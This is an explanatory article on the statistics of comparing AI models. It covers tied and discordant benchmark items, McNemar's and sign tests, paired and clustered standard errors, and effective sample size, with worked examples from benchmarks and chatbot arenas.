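# Ties, Non-Discriminating Items and Effective Sample Size in Model Comparison

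## What is a tie, and what does it take to compare two models?

Model comparison means giving two or more AI models the same kind of work to find out which does it better. Developers use it to decide whether a new version can replace an old one, and buyers use it to choose between products. Much of the material in such a test doesn't separate the models. Two strong models answer most of the same questions correctly and fail many of the same hard ones, and people who read two chatbot answers side by side often have no preference. These outcomes are ties, and when they make up most of the results, it becomes a statistical problem to determine how much the comparison can show. This problem is older than AI. It also arises when doctors test the same patients before and after a treatment, and when chess games end in draws.

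### Benchmarks and arenas

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or prompts) with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest case, an answer earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a model's overall score is the share of items it passes. Because every model gets the same items, the full results form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each model. The grid shows where two models differ, but often only the averages are public. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored in fewer bits to reduce the resources needed to run it) was as good as its original. None of the claims came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question.

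An arena compares models by users' votes, without an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, a public website where a user types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The user can instead vote "tie" or "both are bad". The site is now called Arena, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) lists the same four possible votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. A statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into a strength rating for each model.

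The judge can be a person or an AI model. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a set-up in which an AI judge sees one prompt and two outputs and has to predict which output a human user would prefer. *DSArena* (2026) used both kinds of judge. People cast 2,038 votes on the work of AI data analysts, and three language models then voted on 500 of the same pairs.

Chiang and colleagues write that fixed benchmarks are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but fit open-ended conversation badly, and that their questions can leak into the training data of new models. For the study of ties, it matters more that the two methods define a tie differently. Two models tie on a benchmark when they get the same score, even if one gave a much clearer explanation. In an arena, a voter declares the tie, which may mean that the answers were equally good or that the voter could not decide. Some undecided users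 are never counted, because LMArena, as the site then called itself, told users that there was no pressure to vote when unsure. Researchers also sometimes discard ties. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* removed every tie from its set of 6,858 website comparisons, so that set cannot be used to measure how often users saw no difference.

### A table of 1,000 items

Suppose that models A and B both take a benchmark of 1,000 pass-or-fail items, with these results:

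| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

A scores 84% and B scores 82%, so the gap between them, δ, is 2 percentage points. Both models pass 800 items and both fail another 140. These 940 items are the ties, or concordant items. The other 60 items, which one model passes and the other fails, are discordant, so the discordance rate, d, is 6%.

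The two averages do not determine the rest of the table. Scores of 84% and 82% could come from as few as 20 discordant items, if A passes everything that B passes and 20 items more, or as many as 340, if the models never fail the same item. Singh reports a real case with about 30 times the minimum number of discordant items. He compared two compressed versions of the same small model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, averaging over five runs of the compression. The versions scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. The higher-scoring version alone was right on 9.12% of the problems, and the other alone on 8.54%.

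A discordance rate of 6% is realistic for closely related models. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found a median rate of 12%, and a quarter of the comparisons had rates of about 6% or lower. The typical rate ranged from 3.4% to 14.1% across benchmarks. Unrelated models usually differ on more items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for typical leaderboard pairs, which implies a rate of about 13% for a model with A's score.

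### Ties, saturated items and models that cannot be told apart

In everyday speech, "there was no difference" can mean that two models tied on a single question, that the test was bad, or that the contest was close. Any of these can be true without the others.

A tie on one item concerns only two models and that item, and it does not show that the models are equally good even at that item. A pass is a coarse measurement, so two models that both pass can still differ in skill. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by giving an AI judge only correct solutions, so that every comparison would have been a tie on scores. The judge's verdicts, based on how the models had solved the items, predicted their ability on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a guess from scores alone. However, judges that worked from the models of late 2024 underestimated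 the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025.

A saturated item is one that nearly all the models under comparison pass, or that nearly all fail, so saturation depends on which models are being compared. If A and B both pass an item that a dozen weaker models fail, the item is a tie for this pair but still useful for ranking the other models. The 800 items that A and B both pass may include many like it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses a strict definition, under which an item is saturated once the three strongest models of the previous half-year all pass it.

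People also call a whole benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score, the paper calls this stagnation. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

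In the last case, the overall scores of two models cannot be told apart. This is a conclusion about averages and their uncertainty, and it can hold even when the models disagree on many items. If A alone had passed 40 items and B alone another 40, their scores would be identical. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, and in 128 of those the models passed different items. A visible gap also doesn't guarantee that two models can be told apart. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours, each of 0.8 to 1.3 points, could have been due to chance. He had only the averages, and item-by-item results might have settled some of those three.

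Arena's use of "tie" can be confusing because the word describes both a vote and a leaderboard result. The leaderboard calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A rank spread is the range of positions that the uncertainty in the ratings allows. Two models can therefore be tied on the leaderboard even if no voter ever pressed the "tie" button for them.

### Items as a sample

A score on 1,000 questions is usually meant to measure something wider, such as skill at mathematics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalizes this by treating the questions as a random draw from a "super-population", an imaginary, endless supply of similar questions. Each model then has a true score, the share of the whole supply it would pass. A's 84% is an estimate of its true score, and another draw of 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different figure.

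Wang calls this variation data noise and gives an example. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, one model is right on a random 50 and another on a random 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, the lead of two is weak evidence, because a model's number of right answers typically varies by about five from one draw of 100 questions to the next.

The **standard error** is the typical size of that movement, in the units of the score. For pass-or-fail items it equals √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. For A this is √(0.84 × 0.16/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, and B's is about the same. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many items.

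A **95% confidence interval** runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which is 81.7% to 86.3% for A and 79.6% to 84.4% for B. If evaluators repeatedly drew new items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. This does not mean that the true score has a 95% probability of lying inside any particular interval. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misreadings of this kind in every group.

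The overlap between the intervals for A and B does not prove that the models do not differ, though many readers would take it that way. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give the example of two intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, that overlap even though a direct test finds a difference. Comparing A and B directly requires the standard error of the gap between them. If each model had answered a separate draw of 1,000 items, that standard error would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from −1.3 to +5.3 points.

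A **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, assuming that the true gap is zero and the rest of the statistical model is correct. With separate draws, it would be about 0.23 here. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or below, so this one would not qualify. But a p-value of 0.23 does not show that the models are equal, because zero is one of many gaps that fit the data, as Greenland and colleagues stress. A true lead of 5 points for A also fits, since it lies inside the interval.

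**Power** is the probability, set before the test is run, that the result will be significant if the true gap has a stated size. If the true gap is 2 points and each model answers its own 1,000 items, power is only about 22%, so nearly four in five such comparisons would find no significant difference. People planning a test commonly aim for 80%. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide than power.

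All the figures for the gap assume that A and B answered independently drawn items, but in the table both answered the same 1,000. If those items happen to be easy, both scores rise together. Wang makes the comparison with exams. If one candidate scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's may simply have been easier, so the same ten-point gap is stronger evidence when both sit the same exam. A paired analysis takes advantage of the shared items by working from the score difference on each one, and it usually gives a smaller standard error for the gap.

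### When only these items matter

Sometimes we care only about the questions in the test, not an endless supply of similar ones. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, and a short list of important problems that somebody wants solved. The same is true of an office with 1,000 particular forms to process. If each model always produces the same output from the same input, and A handles 840 of the forms and B 820, then A is better at this job by exactly 20 forms, and the comparison needs no standard error for the choice of items. Without that assumption, there may still be prediction noise, the variation that comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs.

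NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar items. In the institute's analysis of 22 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be correct, so anyone who reports that A beats B should say which kind of accuracy they mean.

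For most benchmarks, people care about the wider target, and the population view is the only way to quantify it. But that view is an assumption. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, while granting that people may have picked the examples by hand. Nobody can inspect the imaginary supply of questions to check how well a benchmark represents it. The safest reading is that a result carries over to further questions that the same people would have written in the same way. Whether it carries over to mathematics in general depends on the benchmark's design, which a standard error does not measure.

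### 1,000 items or 60?

Both models got the same result on 940 of the 1,000 items in the table. Without those items, A still wins 40 of the remaining 60 and B wins 20. Only these 60 matter for deciding which model is better, a point that Kübler and colleagues trace to the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947. On that view, the evaluators ran 1,000 items but could use only 60. But the agreed items matter for interpreting the scores themselves, as Kübler and colleagues accept. On the 60 items alone, A would score 67% and B 33%, so the gap would appear to be 33 points instead of 2.

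## How much evidence is left when two models agree on most items?

Of the 60 discordant items in the table, A wins 40 and B wins 20. If the two models were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to win any of these items, as in a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then occur only about 1.3% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation for A's lead. This calculation is the sign test, which Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, calls probably the oldest statistical test in existence, dating its first use to 1710.

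### From coin tosses to McNemar's test

Let b be the number of items that only A passes, and c the number that only B passes. If the models are equally good, b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses, which averages (b + c)/2 and has a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. Subtracting the average from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

For the table, z is 20/√60, or about 2.6. When b + c is reasonably large, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. A z of 2.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01.

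McNemar's test is the same calculation. Textbooks often give it in squared form, (b − c)²/(b + c), which analysts compare with a chi-squared distribution. Neither form uses the concordant items, which are the 800 that both models pass and the 140 that both fail. The result would be the same with 94,000 concordant items instead of 940.

If we treat the two averages as independent, z is 1.2, which gives the earlier p-value of 0.23. If the true gap is 2 points and the true discordance rate is 6%, pairing raises the power of a 1,000-item test from about 22% to about 73%.

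### How often the models differ, and who wins when they do

It is easier to see why ties drop out if we split the comparison into two unknown rates, the discordance rate d and the probability π that A wins a discordant item. A wins a random item with probability dπ, B wins it with probability d(1 − π), and the two tie with probability 1 − d.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed results, viewed as a function of these unknown rates. With n items, of which m = b + c are discordant, it is proportional to

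dᵐ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵐ × πᵇ(1 − π)ᶜ

The n − m ties appear only in the part that contains d. The part that contains π depends only on b and c, so adding or removing ties leaves the evidence about π unchanged. In the table, the best estimate of π is 40/60, or two thirds, however many ties there are.

The gap combines both rates. It is the probability that A wins an item minus the probability that B does:

δ = dπ − d(1 − π) = d(2π − 1)

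For the table this is 0.06 × 1/3, or 2 points. The sign of the gap depends only on whether π is above or below one half. Ties therefore carry no information about which model is better, but they limit the size of the gap, which cannot exceed d. With 940 ties in 1,000 items, the 95% interval for d runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%, so a true gap of ten points is very unlikely, whichever model is ahead.

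A p-value from the sign test therefore does not measure practical importance. A lead of 40 to 20 gives the same p-value whether the benchmark has 60 items, where the gap is 33 percentage points, or 100,000 items, where it is 0.02 points.

The separation depends on having no prior reason to link d and π. Suppose an analyst knows that B is a compressed copy of A, and believes that badly damaged copies differ from the original on more items and lose a larger share of those items. For that analyst, a low discordance rate is indirect evidence that π is close to one half. The test results support this inference only when combined with the analyst's beliefs about compression.

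### Why pairing narrows the error bar

The paired standard error comes from the score differences on the individual items. In the table, the difference is +1 on 40 items, −1 on 20 and 0 on 940. The average difference is δ. The average squared difference is d, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, which here is

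d − δ² = 0.06 − 0.0004 = 0.0596

Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.77 points, less than half the unpaired figure of 1.7. The 95% interval for the gap is now +0.5 to +3.5 points, compared with −1.3 to +5.3 in the unpaired analysis.

Wang derives the same formula and shows that the bootstrap also gives it. A bootstrap draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the gap. It does this thousands of times to measure how much the gap varies. The sign test differs very slightly because it assumes δ is zero, so it uses d where the other two use d − δ². For the table, this changes z from 2.59 to 2.58.

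The paired variance can also be written in terms of the correlation between the two models' scores. Miller gives it as

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages and r is the correlation. If the models' successes were unrelated, both would pass 0.84 × 0.82, or about 69%, of the items. In fact both pass 80%. This excess of 11 points is the covariance, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.79. Putting that into the formula gives 0.77 points again. The two versions are algebraically the same, but the second shows that the gain from pairing grows with the models' agreement about which items are hard.

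How much pairing helps depends on the two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. An unpaired analysis would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one (range 1.33 to 5.39). For A and B the figure is 4.7, near the top of that range, because their discordance rate is low. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, where pairing reduces the gap needed for significance from 12 points to 8.

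Miller recommends that technical reports include the paired standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models on the same items. For pass-or-fail items, publishing the discordance rate next to the two scores would be enough. A reader could then calculate b as n(d + δ)/2 and c as n(d − δ)/2, and run the test without seeing the individual answers.

### The same gap with more disagreement

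A 2-point gap on 1,000 items can be strong evidence or almost none. In each row of this table, A scores 84% and B scores 82%:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Discordance rate | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% | 4.5 | below 0.0001 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 40 | 20 | 6% | 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 75 | 55 | 13% | 1.8 | 0.08 | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| 110 | 90 | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
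| 180 | 160 | 34% | 1.1 | 0.28 | −1.6 to 5.6 |

A leads by 20 items in every row, but that lead is stronger evidence when the models agree on more items, because 200 fair coin tosses produce a lead of 20 or more fairly often and 20 tosses almost never do. The row with 13% is close to Wang's rule of thumb for typical leaderboard pairs, so a 2-point gap between two unrelated models on 1,000 items would usually fall short of significance.

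In the last row, the models never fail the same item, and the paired interval is slightly wider than the unpaired one. If the models' successes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 28% of items, and the paired and unpaired standard errors would be equal. When they differ on more items than that, their successes are negatively correlated, so the paired standard error is larger. This seldom happens in practice, because items that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others.

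### When only a handful of items differ

The normal distribution approximates coin tosses well when there are 60 of them, but not when there are five. For small counts, analysts can use the exact version of the test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. If all five discordant items go to the same model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. With six it is 0.031. Six is therefore the smallest number of discordant items that can give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the benchmark, and all six must go to the same model. If the other model wins one item, the leader needs eight, and if it wins two, the leader needs ten.

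This minimum applies to the exact test, and other versions have different minimums. The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the lead before computing z, to allow for counts being whole numbers. The mid-p version starts from the exact p-value but counts only half the probability of the observed result. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version gives a false positive, meaning a significant result when there is no true difference. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal rate of 5%, and the last two columns of the table show the results.

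| Version | p for 40 against 20 | p for 5 against 0 | Fewest items, all one way, for significance | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.010 | 0.025 | 4 | 4.30% | 5.37% |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.014 | 0.074 | 6 | 1.90% | 3.57% |
| Exact | 0.013 | 0.063 | 6 | 2.01% | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.010 | 0.031 | 5 | 3.49% | 4.95% |

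The normal approximation's false-positive rate averages near 5% over all the numbers of discordant items that might turn up, but it varies with that number. When two equally good models differ on exactly four items, the rate is 12.5%, because the approximation gives a significant result if all four favor the same model, which happens one time in eight. With three or fewer discordant items, it never gives a significant result. The exact test keeps the rate at or below 5% for every number of discordant items, but has lower power as a result.

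Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected version. They recommend mid-p, or the normal approximation for analysts who can accept small but frequent violations of the 5% limit. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of methods for assessing clinical AI models, also notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The evalci library by Chandrahas nevertheless uses the two versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject, the exact test below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected test above that. These two versions miss some real differences but do not cause extra false alarms. In simulations with 500 items, Kotawala found a median power of 76% for them and 79% for the others. For most comparisons mid-p seems the better default, though the exact test makes sense where a wrong claim of superiority would have serious consequences.

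The choice of test version sometimes determines whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. One of the medical examples in Fagerland and colleagues' paper concerns 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven changed for the worse and one for the better, which gives p-values of 0.034 with the normal approximation, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.070 with the exact test. The same problem can occur on large benchmarks. Kotawala compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The gap was 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from the normal approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. A result that crosses 0.05 when the test version changes is borderline under every version, and it would be a mistake to read much into which side it falls on.

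Confidence intervals are less robust than p-values. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals that rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws are roughly normally distributed. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true scores they knew, and counted how often each interval contained the true score. For a single model on 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On very small tests, the interval can shrink to a single point, as when a model passes all 20 of 20 items and gets a score of 100% with a standard error of zero.

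When two models were compared on the same small set of items, both the normal interval and the bootstrap interval contained the true gap much less often than they should have. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval instead. Their method draws 10,000 possible combinations of the two true scores and a correlation, weights each by how well it predicts the four counts in the table, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the weight. Its coverage was close to the stated level at every size. The main simulations favoured it because they generated data from the same distributions it used as starting assumptions. But when Bowyer and colleagues removed that advantage, its coverage still approached the right level at least as quickly as the paired normal interval's did.

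These findings can be reconciled with those of Fagerland and colleagues, who were measuring false positives and so considered only pairs with no true difference. Bowyer and colleagues drew each pair's true scores at random between 0 and 100%, so their pairs differed by 33 points on average. When they made the true scores equal, the normal and Bayesian intervals performed about equally well, but the normal interval did worse by comparison as the gap grew. So the normal approximation is fairly safe for deciding whether two closely matched models differ, but less safe for estimating a large gap from a small test. Wang adds that with 100 questions the errors matter only for very small p-values.

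Bowyer and colleagues choose not to name a number of items above which the normal approximation is safe. For pass-or-fail comparisons with many ties, the number of discordant items is a better guide than the size of the benchmark. A 1,000-item test on which two models differ five times is a small sample for this purpose. If they never differ, the paired standard error is zero, so z is 0/0 and the normal interval for the gap runs from 0 to 0. That interval implies that the models are exactly equal, which no finite sample of items can prove.

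### Dropping, splitting or randomising the ties

Statisticians have not always agreed that ties should be dropped. When W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood described the sign test in 1946, they proposed counting half of the ties for each side. In a 1951 textbook with F. J. Massey, Dixon advised leaving them out instead. Hemelrijk, who recounts this history, proved that dropping ties gives the more powerful test and that its advantage grows with the share of ties.

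The table of 1,000 items is an extreme case. Splitting the 940 ties gives A 510 wins and B 490. If we treat these as 1,000 coin tosses, z is 20/√1,000, or 0.6, and the p-value is 0.53. Splitting multiplies z by the square root of d, which here reduces it to about a quarter of its proper value. Even if A had won all 60 discordant items, z would have reached only 1.9, still short of significance, so a test like this produces no false positives only because it cannot produce any positive result.

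Splitting ties gives the correct gap of 2 points (51% minus 49%), but the coin-toss formula makes the error bar too wide. It assumes that each of the 1,000 items was a full win for one model or the other, when 940 were ties. Counting a tie as half a win is harmless if we calculate the variance from the actual item scores of 1, ½ or 0, which brings z back to 2.6.

A third option is to toss a coin for each tie and award the item to whichever model wins the toss. This keeps the false-positive rate at its proper level, because if the models are equal, all 1,000 outcomes are fair tosses. But 940 tosses typically shift the lead by about 31 items in either direction, which is more than A's real lead of 20. With the data in the table, fewer than one set of tosses in ten would give a significant result, and two analysts with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. Putter showed in 1955 that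 randomising ties lowers the power of the one-sided sign test, both in small samples and in the large-sample limit.

Putter also proposed a version that takes ties into account instead of dropping or randomising them. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, proved that in large samples no other one-sided test with the same false-positive rate has more power. This is consistent with the claim that ties carry no information about direction, because dropping them achieves the same power in large samples, since the likelihood separates d from π. Any advantage from keeping ties must come in small samples, where knowing the total number of items can help to set the significance threshold more precisely.

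Fagerland and colleagues' comparison indicates roughly how much a test can gain by using the ties. It included an exact unconditional test, which uses the same z but calculates its probability over every table that the full set of items could have produced, with any number of ties. Since the true discordance rate is unknown, the test uses the rate that gives the largest p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.73%, against 3.49% for mid-p, which ignores the ties, and the two tests needed almost the same number of pairs to reach any given power.

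## What does effective sample size mean for a comparison?

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much evidence as the data. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) defines it as the size of an independent sample that would be as precise as the correlated one. Neither definition specifies what counts as one observation or what the analyst wants to estimate, so the same data can have several effective sample sizes. An analyst could fairly describe the table of 1,000 items as 60, 1,000 or about 4,700 observations.

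### 60 items or 4,700

The effective sample size for deciding which model is better is 60, because the sign test uses only the discordant items and treats each one as a coin toss.

A natural baseline for estimating the size of the gap is a test in which each model answers its own random items. The per-item variance of the gap is then the sum of the two models' variances, 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.282. With shared items it is 0.060, 4.7 times smaller, so A and B would each have to answer about 4,700 separate items to estimate the gap as precisely as 1,000 shared items do.

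Winning two thirds of 60 discordant items is as strong evidence for A as leading by 2 points with 4,700 separate items per model. The first gives a z of 1/3 × √60 and the second gives 0.02/√(0.282/4,700), both about 2.6. One discordant item provides as much evidence as many ordinary answers because A leads by 33 points on the discordant items and by only 2 points overall.

The two counts diverge as ties accumulate. Suppose the models answer another 9,000 items, tie on all of them, and pass them at about the same rate as before. The count for direction stays at 60, while the count for the size of the gap rises to about 470,000 items per model. The gap is now 0.2 points, with a very narrow error bar. It would be a mistake to quote the 470,000 as proof that A is better, or the 60 as a sign that the gap is poorly known.

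Psychometricians instead measure the information in an item, which depends on how well its difficulty matches the models' ability. All the counts so far assume that the items are independent draws, but on many benchmarks they are not.

### Items that come in groups

A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. The **intra-cluster correlation** (ICC) is the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters instead of within them. It is 0 when scores from the same cluster are no more alike than any other scores, and 1 when a model passes or fails each cluster as a whole.

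If every cluster has m items, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The 1 stands for an item's own variance. The rest comes from its covariances with the m − 1 other items in the cluster, each equal to the ICC times that variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 defined it as the actual variance divided by the variance under simple random sampling. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives Kish's effective sample size.

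Even weak correlation within clusters greatly reduces the effective sample size when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the example of an ICC of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25. In the second case, 1,000 items give about as much information as 290 independent ones. The error bar is 1.8 times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 were independent, because it grows with the square root of the design effect.

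The formula also implies that a cluster is never worth more than 1/ICC independent items, however many items it contains. With an ICC of 0.1, 1,000 questions about one passage are worth fewer than ten questions on unrelated passages, so a benchmark's designers gain more from adding new passages than from adding questions about the old ones.

Kish's effective sample size is an approximation for variances. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* warns that using it in an exact binomial calculation is only a rough shortcut. This warning matters most when there are few discordant items.

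### What clustering costs on three benchmarks

Analysts do not need the ICC if they have the item-by-item scores. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a correction to the ordinary (naive) one:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. A pair increases the sum when both scores are above average or both are below. If items in the same cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction is close to zero.

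Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Variance is the square of the standard error, so dividing the number of items by the square of the ratio gives the effective number. The ICCs in the last column are rough estimates based on the average cluster size.

| Benchmark | Cluster | Items | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ naive SE | Effective items | Implied ICC |
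|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.1 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large. DROP's questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, so counting its 588 passages instead would underestimate the effective sample size. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading-comprehension tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

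### The differences matter, not the scores

These ratios apply to a single model's score, not to the gap between two models. A difficult passage lowers the scores of both A and B, and a paired analysis cancels this shared effect, leaving any tendency for one model to do unusually well on particular passages.

Suppose the 1,000 items in the table are 100 passages with ten questions each. Both models pass nearly everything on the easy passages and fail nearly everything on the hard ones, so each model's scores are heavily clustered. If the 60 discordant items fall in 60 different passages, the design effect for the differences between the models is just under 1, so A's lead of 40 to 20 is as convincing as it would be if the items were independent.

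Suppose instead that A alone passes all ten questions on four passages, B alone passes all ten on two others, and the models tie everywhere else. The scores, the gap and the discordance rate are unchanged, so readers could not detect the difference from the published averages. But A has won four passages to two, and the effective count for direction is six. The design effect for the differences is 10, z falls from 2.6 to 0.8, and the 95% interval for the gap widens to (−2.8, +6.8) points.

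Miller's paired version of the clustered formula handles both cases because it applies the same sum to the score differences. A statistical model with a shared effect for each cluster may not handle both. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, points out that such an effect contributes little to the contrasts between language models, as he found with subject areas in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. But his statistical model has no effect for one language model being better on a particular cluster, so it assumes that the differences are independent within clusters. An analyst needs to check that assumption.

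### Near-duplicate items

Benchmarks built by filling templates automatically can have very large clusters of questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 questions per rule. The paper reports an average ICC of 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

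That figure looks too low. With an ICC of 0.90 and a typical accuracy of 75%, a model's accuracy would have to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points. De Silva and colleagues measured 22 points, and models scored exactly 0% or 100% in only 7.3% of cases. Their confidence intervals with the rule as the unit were 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10. That leaves roughly 500 effective questions, which is still a loss of about nine tenths.

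Clustering affected the comparison between the top two models less than it affected single scores. A paired test that treated all 5,180 questions as independent gave a t-value (nearly the same as z for samples this large) of 1.43 and a p-value of 0.15. A test that used one average difference per rule gave a t-value of 0.66 and a p-value of 0.51. The design effect for the differences is therefore about 5, half the design effect for single scores, if we ignore a small change in how the two tests weight the questions. Pairing removed some of the clustering, but the two models still did relatively better on different rules.

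Paraphrases raise the same problem in safety testing. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compares models before and after further training to see whether their behavior has become less safe. Two of his tests each have 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts per test. He treats the question as the independent unit, and his bootstrap draws whole questions with all their paraphrases. With an ICC of 0.5, the 180 prompts would carry about as much information as 51 independent ones. A bootstrap that draws individual prompts would ignore the correlation between paraphrases. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge a similar flaw in the bootstrap behind their Bradley-Terry ratings, which resamples questions instead of rules.

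### Repeated runs

Running a benchmark ten times does not give ten times as many independent items. Suppose models A and B each give the same answers on every run, and someone pools ten runs of 1,000 items as 10,000 items. A now wins 400 discordant items and B wins 200, so z rises from 2.6 to 8.2, although the nine extra runs added no information. Each item is a cluster of ten results with an ICC of 1. Miller warns against pooling for this reason and advises averaging the runs on each item before computing the standard error.

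Models' outputs vary between runs, but often too little for repeated runs to add much information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate each answer in a set ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between repeated ratings of an answer was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Even at the lowest correlation, no number of repeated ratings would be worth more than two independent ones. Treating the ten ratings as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.8 in the median case.

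### Votes from the same user

Votes in an arena can be related because they concern the same prompt or because the same person cast them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tested for dependence between votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena data by comparing ordinary standard errors with standard errors clustered by prompt. The median ratio of the two was 1.000 and the 99th percentile was below 1.001, because users seldom type the same prompt.

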